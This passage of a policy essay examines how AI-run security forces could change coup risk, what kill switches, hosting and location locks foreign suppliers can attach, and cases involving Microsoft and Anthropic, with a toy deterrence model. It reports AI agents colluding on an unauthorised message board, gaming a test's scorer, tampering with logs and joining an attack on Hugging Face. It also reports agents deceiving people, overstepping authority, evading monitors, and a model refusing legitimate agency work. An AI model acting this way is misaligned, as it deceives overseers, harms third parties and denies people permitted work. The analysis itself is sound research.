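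*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers threats from people already in power, from staff at the companies that build automated forces, and from foreign enemies. An enemy that hacks such a force can disable it but may also end up commanding it, which makes the enemy another possible holder of control. Human armies have no close equivalent, because a foreign power can bribe a few colonels but can't take over an entire officer corps overnight.

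The president's case might not be good news overall, even though it looks good for coup risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, explains why. A government that relies on human police and soldiers can't mistreat them or their families too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. Automating the security forces weakens both checks, and better surveillance may let a ruler stop protests before they have any effect.

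How much a country loses depends on how well those checks worked before. Human discretion offers some protection, but an unreliable one, since Liberia's soldiers obeyed the order to fire in 1979. Atkinson found that US training made armies more likely to refuse such orders. A president who replaces a US-trained army with an AI force loyal to him could therefore be removing that benefit of foreign training along with the coup risk it can bring.

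The danger may also be smaller because a careful plotter might fear losing power to the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who uses AI to seize power would make it very easy for the AI to keep that power, because he has to trust the system and can't easily use people to control it. But people who attempt coups tend to accept large risks, and one who already trusts a system to run his army may not see this as an additional risk.

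AI might also remove some of the grievances behind coups. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that AI could strengthen weak institutions through better records, better coordination and less corruption. In the model, stronger institutions raise s, the value of life under the present government. Whether AI has this effect probably depends on whether it helps officials supervise each other or replaces them.

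The same paper hypothesizes that governments under military threat will take the greatest risks with AI systems. They should value speed and autonomy more, so they may give the systems wider permissions and more access to sensitive information. This resembles Scharpf's finding that governments enrolled more soldiers at the School of the Americas after guerrilla attacks. If the hypothesis is right, the states that give AI systems the most authority will often have the least time to check who controls those systems.

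All of these works have to rely on argument and analogy. Their argument about exclusive access seems the strongest, because it depends only on an AI force following orders and few people being able to give them. The argument about hidden loyalties requires more assumptions, including that someone builds one in and that nobody finds it in time.

### Whether developers instil more restraint than officer courses do

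An AI developer is better placed to instil restraint than the instructors on an officers' course. The developer shapes nearly everything the system learns, so there is no earlier career to outweigh the training, and the system has no family or promotion to worry about later. The developer can also check the result by giving the actual system an order to put down protests thousands of times in simulation and counting how often it complies, whereas Joyce's survey in Liberia could only describe such an order.

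Two non-military findings from 2026 suggest that developers can't yet rely on this advantage. In July, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings of his investigation with two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

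About 1,200 agents were running in separate, supposedly isolated environments, but they communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. Within four hours they developed a universal cheat for the test. They then spent days looking for ways to make the scoring program accept cheats and tried to tamper with logs. According to METR's August report, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

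That is about 58 percent, so the agents didn't all act alike. One declined to take part after judging another agent's activity malicious, according to an extract discussed under LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. An AI force might therefore split more than the argument about identical copies suggests. But these agents cooperated on a large scale through a message board without the shared background that helped Guinea's German-speaking plotters.

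The incident is only weak evidence about how a military system would behave, because hacking was the agents' assigned task, and METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The investigation was also short. According to beSpacific's 2026 repost of the report, the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They say that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. A small country whose imported force had misbehaved might get even less access to the supplier's records.

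OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant to obedience. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved the release in September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. In some tests it carried on without asking for permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions.

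Armies face the same trade-off, since Savage and Caverley think that being able to act without detailed orders is one of the skills that make a coup easier. A state at war will want an AI force that keeps going when communications fail, but such a force may be less likely to stop and ask. It is reassuring that OpenAI found the problem and held the model back, but a supplier whose customer is losing a war might not hold back its own.

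METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. On this evidence, an AI force that plots for itself is a less immediate worry than one that takes drastic steps to complete a task it was given. Such persistence would help a coup plotter who was giving the force its tasks.

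A system that stays within its authorised scope may also lack the restraint that matters most in a coup, which is recognising an illegal order and refusing it. Suppose the general staff has legal control of an AI force and orders it to surround the palace. A perfectly obedient system would do so, because the order came from an authorised user. A developer who trains a system only to obey has already made the choice that Liberia's soldiers faced.

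Designing an AI force to refuse some orders creates new problems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience. A person in the chain of command could still block an order, but only if the force can't operate without him. If the system is supposed to refuse, plotters may try to convince it that the president's orders are the illegal ones. Courts and parliaments often disagree for months about whose orders are legal, but a coup may be over in an afternoon. Many rulers would also hesitate to buy a force that might refuse to obey them, especially if a foreign company had written the rules for refusal.

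A ruler may be able to monitor an AI force's reasoning, which he could never do with his officers. METR found that the most advanced models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Real monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, although their quality varied and agents could disable or fool them. Monitoring helps against a system that misbehaves, but much less against a human plotter who commands it, since he may also control the monitoring.

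### Systems for internal security and for external defence

Scharpf and Savage found that counterinsurgency courses, unlike conventional ones, increased soldiers' political influence. AI systems built for internal security may similarly be more dangerous to civilian government than those built for external defence, but this is conjecture, because nobody has compared the two.

Part of Savage's explanation probably doesn't apply here, because there is little reason to think a surveillance system would come to resent the government as an officer might. But the people who operate it could. Analysts who spend every day looking for enemies among their fellow citizens could change much like officers who took counterinsurgency courses.

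A better reason to expect a difference is what each system can do. A system built for internal security may have detailed maps of the capital, records on opposition politicians and permission to operate among civilians. A coup plotter could use all of these, as could a president who wants to stay in office without elections. Coastal radar or air defence is much less useful to someone trying to take a television station. On this reasoning, an internal-security system increases the power of whoever controls access to it, so it should make coups more likely if the general staff controls access and self-coups more likely if the president does.

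The distinction could be less clear for AI than for training courses. An officer can't easily swap one kind of training for another, but a software update or a change in permissions might move a general-purpose planning system from border defence to the capital. We could then infer little about the risk from the buyer's name for the system.

Coup-prone governments may prefer AI forces suited to internal security, since many of them are fighting insurgents at home. If they buy AI forces for the same reasons that earlier governments sent soldiers to the School of the Americas, most of those forces will be able to operate in the buyers' own cities.

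## Conditions that foreign AI suppliers can attach

A foreign supplier that sells an AI force can keep some control over it by attaching conditions to the sale. Some conditions are only promises in a contract. Others work through the system itself, so they could matter during a coup as well as after it.

### Forms of condition and how fast they work

A use policy lists what the customer agrees not to do with a system. The supplier has to find out about a breach before it can complain, sue or end the contract. An export licence comes from the supplier's government, which can refuse a sale, attach limits to it or withdraw permission later. Withdrawal stops further deliveries and support, but the buyer keeps what it has already received.

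With hosted access, the buyer's forces use the system over a network, and the supplier or cloud company that controls the servers can cut off access. A supplier can also withhold updates, so that the system keeps working but gradually becomes outdated. A lock restricts a system to certain places or approved users. For example, a border-defence system might be locked so that it won't operate within 50 kilometres of the capital.

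| Condition | Who can trigger it | How fast it works | Likely effect during a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use policy | Supplier | Weeks or months | Almost none |
| Export licence | Supplier's government | Days to months | Little, since it mainly stops later deliveries |
| Hosted access | Supplier, cloud company, or a government that can give them orders | Minutes to hours after a decision | Possibly decisive |
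| Withheld updates | Supplier or its government | Months | Little |
| Location or user lock | Supplier sets it in advance | At once | Large, if it covers the capital or excludes the plotters |

These times are rough estimates, and a supplier's managers may take much longer to make a decision than its engineers take to carry it out. Withholding an update could do harm sooner if the update fixes a flaw that an enemy's hackers know about. A location lock works automatically, but engineers with physical access to the equipment may be able to remove the lock or feed it a false location.

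A supplier can also train a use policy into a model, which then immediately refuses some requests without anyone at the company noticing them. In 2025, such refusals unintentionally obstructed legitimate work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, and the model refused some of its prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the government and its other suppliers to fix the problem.

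Aid donors can put pressure on a junta only after it takes power. In the two-stage model, this pressure lowers b, the value to a plotter of trying to rule without elections. A supplier that hosts the force could also act during the coup, which would lower a, the plotter's chance of success. If the coup succeeded anyway, the supplier could put pressure on the new rulers as a donor does, by refusing to serve them until they hold an election.

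The supplier would have to act on much worse information than a donor does, though. By the time a donor suspends aid, everyone knows who has taken power. A supplier might have an hour to decide, while reports conflict and two groups of officials each claim to be the lawful government.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) replied on 15 August that its standard terms prohibit this, and hired a law firm to review the allegations. The company announced the result on 25 September, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update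 on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specified cloud storage and AI services for the unit.

Microsoft was therefore willing and able to enforce its terms against the army of a friendly state. But it took 50 days to act after the newspaper report, and it might not have acted without one. Smith said the company doesn't look at customers' content in this kind of investigation, so the reviewers worked from financial statements, emails and other business records. He thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't see.

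A supplier with similar privacy rules would probably miss the preparations for a coup. It would hear about the coup itself quickly, since plotters usually announce their success on television, but by then it might be too late to cut off access.

The delay also gave the unit time to adapt, so it may have kept its archive despite losing a supplier. The unit appears to have moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article, according to the Guardian's account, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, though neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

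Microsoft disabled services to one Israeli military unit while continuing its cybersecurity work for Israel. To help stop a coup, a supplier might likewise cut off a rebel battalion and leave the rest of the army's systems running, provided the battalion had separate accounts and hadn't taken over anyone else's.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two conditions on the use of its AI. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes the two uses it wouldn't allow as mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department had accepted both limits earlier, but in autumn 2025 it asked for a contract covering all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

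On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he might label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department formally applied the label in early March.

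Anthropic had little ability to enforce the limits it was defending. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual. Once Claude was running on the department's systems, the company couldn't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. It couldn't send an update as an ordinary software firm might, because each new version is a separate model that the government and its cloud providers test before use. Much of this comes from Anthropic's own evidence, which the judge noted the government hadn't rebutted. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) makes the same claims in a related case.

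The department had said it feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Government lawyers later retreated from this argument. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, also claimed that the company had wanted the department to telephone for permission whenever it needed an exception. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its use policy. Anthropic says that such decisions belong to the military and that its two limits concern broad areas of use. A company with this view might be reluctant to decide during a coup which general was giving lawful orders.

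The US government's withdrawal from Claude shows how much the way a system is installed affects how quickly a customer can stop using it. The federal personnel office blocked access to Claude on the day of Trump's order, and several other civilian agencies did so within a week. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove it. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quoted a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. A small army that had built most of its work around one system would probably need longer than the Pentagon to replace it, so a sudden cut-off by the supplier would hurt it badly.

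Two courts have ruled on the Pentagon's penalties against Anthropic, under different statutes. In August 2026, a California judge decided that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation of the company as a supply chain risk. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse work it considered authorised. The judges didn't doubt the company's intentions but considered them irrelevant.

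The majority worried more about the next version of Claude than about a remote switch. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the "kill switch" and considering how unpredictable the model was, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court will probably agree to rehear it.

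Neither case concerned a coup, and none of the disputed limits was about seizing power. To stop a coup, a supplier would need both the will and the ability to cut off its services within hours, and these cases suggest that it may have only one. Microsoft could turn off its services but was slow to find a reason to, while Anthropic had reasons but no way to turn its services off.

### How a cut-off changes the plotter's choice

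This example extends Goemans and Marinov's model to suppliers, which they don't discuss, and uses invented numbers. A group of officers plans to seize power using an AI force that a foreign company hosts. Their chance of success is a = 0.5. Trying to rule without elections is worth b = 0.8, holding elections is worth m = 0.5 and staying loyal is worth s = 0.3. The prize V is the larger of b and m, so the attempt is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. They go ahead because this is more than s.

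Suppose losing the AI force halfway through would cut their chance of success to 0.2. If they are sure the supplier will act, the attempt is worth only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so they stay loyal.

They will usually be unsure. If q is the chance they give to a cut-off, the attempt is worth

0.8 × (0.5 − 0.3q) = 0.40 − 0.24q,

which falls below 0.3 only when q is above about 0.42. More generally, if a₀ is the chance of success with the force and a₁ the chance without it, the officers stay loyal when

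q > (a₀ − s/V) / (a₀ − a₁).

| Situation | a₀ | a₁ | V | Chance of a cut-off needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 42% |
| More capable officers | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 65% |
| Plotters have a modest backup system | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 83% |
| Plotters have a good backup system | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | No cut-off is enough |
| More capable officers, and donors insist on elections | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20% |

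A threshold of 42 percent can be hard to reach because several things have to go right for a cut-off to work. Suppose the supplier has a 90 percent chance of noticing the coup in time, a 70 percent chance of deciding to act against it and a 60 percent chance of acting before the outcome is settled. The chance of all three is only 38 percent, so the officers go ahead even though each step is more likely than not. Raising the last figure to 80 percent, perhaps by rehearsing the cut-off, would bring the total to 50 percent and deter them.

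The last row combines aid conditions with a possible cut-off. Donor pressure alone did not deter officers in the earlier case, where training had raised their chance of success to 0.7. The same pressure is just about enough if the officers also see a one in five chance of losing the AI force.

Deterrence depends only on what officers believe, so a secret switch might defeat a coup but couldn't discourage one. To deter plotters, a supplier would have to publish its rule and probably tie it to somebody else's decision, such as a declaration by a regional organisation. That would make the threat more believable but slower to carry out, because officials can take months over such declarations, as Washington did after Niger's 2023 coup.

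### When the switch is missing or in the wrong hands

A supplier can't recall a model that runs on the buyer's own computers, because the buyer has a copy of the weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training and that determine what the model does. Anthropic's position with the Pentagon was much like this. The supplier can still refuse to provide the next model, but that makes no difference on the day of a coup.

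Most armies will want local copies of AI systems for ordinary military reasons, because a force that depends on servers abroad stops working when an enemy cuts the cable or jams the satellite link. Plotters could disable a president's guard in the same way if it relied on a hosted system, without the supplier's help. Requiring an army to use the supplier's servers is the most useful condition against a coup, but it is also the one a sensible general would try hardest to keep out of the contract, even if he had no intention of staging a coup.

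Plotters might also prepare an open model, one whose developer publishes the weights, to replace a foreign supplier's. Edwards and Emberson estimated for the research group Epoch AI in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A model that far behind would probably be good enough to coordinate a few hundred soldiers.

Before an open model can run an AI force, though, somebody has to connect it to the drones, radios and records that the old system used, and test that it works. Plotters can do this beforehand because they choose the date, provided they can hide the work, but a president whom the supplier cuts off without warning can't. Open models may therefore weaken the supplier's threat to cut off service to careful conspirators, while giving the government much less protection against a cutoff.

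Competition from rivals should weaken a supplier's power to demand elections after a coup more than its power to stop the coup. The Israeli unit was reportedly considering another cloud company, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. A junta could probably find another supplier too, as the Sahel's rulers found a new military patron in Russia. But if changing suppliers takes an army months, a rival can't help officers who lose their system during a coup.

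The supplier's government may want the coup to succeed, and a supplier based in Washington or Beijing would have trouble defying its government. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, but the threat shows that a government may try to force a company to drop its conditions. A foreign president who had relied on those conditions would have no say in the decision. If officers expect the supplier's government to support them, q falls to zero, and they may even hope that the supplier will disable the president's guard.

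That possibility can lead officers to attempt a coup they would not otherwise attempt. Suppose the president's office controls the AI force, and officers have a 0.1 chance of success against it. The president has let his old guard shrink, so the officers' chance would rise to 0.5 if the supplier switched the force off. With V still at 0.8, they would attempt a coup if they put the probability of a switch-off above about 69 percent. They could try to make a switch-off more likely, for instance by persuading the supplier that the president was about to cancel an election.

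Suppliers can also make honest mistakes, and because coups are rare, most of their alarms may be false. In a country with a 2 percent yearly risk of a coup attempt, a supplier might detect 90 percent of attempts but also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. Only about 27 percent of its alarms would then be real. If it cut access at every alarm, it would cut off a lawful government almost three times for each coup attempt it interrupted. Waiting for better evidence would reduce the false alarms, but the supplier would miss more real attempts.

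### Accepting dependence or insisting on national control

A poor country with a history of coups might reasonably accept a foreign switch. It probably can't build its own AI force, so it will depend on somebody else whatever the contract says. A switch that deters officers would also save some of what rulers spend on coup-proofing. And if the rule covers presidents who ignore their term limits as well as generals who stage coups, a president who buys the system makes the opposition a promise that he or she can't easily break. Regional democracy clauses work similarly.

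These advantages depend on the supplier applying its rule to friends and enemies alike. Donors have often excused coups in countries they needed, and AI suppliers may do the same. A supplier could also use the switch for other purposes. If a foreign company can disable a government's army, that government is in a weak position when the company's home state asks for mining rights or a military base.

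The sovereignty objection is that an elected government should decide, within the law, how to use its own armed forces. The Trump administration made this argument against Anthropic, and Thayer (2026) makes it for the America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He thinks the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. In his view, a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but an army has to be able to rely on what it buys.

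Thayer's argument is stronger for a small importing state than for the United States. Americans can pass laws that bind Anthropic, and the Pentagon has other suppliers and the staff to test each model. Voters in a country that imports its AI force have no such power over the company. If the Pentagon regarded contractual limits alone as a threat to its operations, a defence minister elsewhere has good reason to worry about limits backed by a switch.

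In practice, national control means control by the president's office or the general staff. Removing a foreign supplier's ability to shut off a force's AI does not stop either from using that force to take or keep power. Supporters of national control therefore need a domestic check to replace the foreign one, such as joint approval for any operation in the capital. Such checks tend to be weakest in countries with frequent coups.

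A government can accept different conditions for different systems. It could insist on local control of air defence, since a mistaken cut-off might lose a war and a coup plotter would gain little from controlling it. For systems that patrol the capital, it could accept hosting by the supplier or a location lock, because plotters would gain most from these systems and police could cover a short interruption. The supplier might also agree to act only at the request of a domestic body, such as the constitutional court. Plotters would then have a reason to arrest the judges first, so the contract would need to specify what happens if nobody can reach them.
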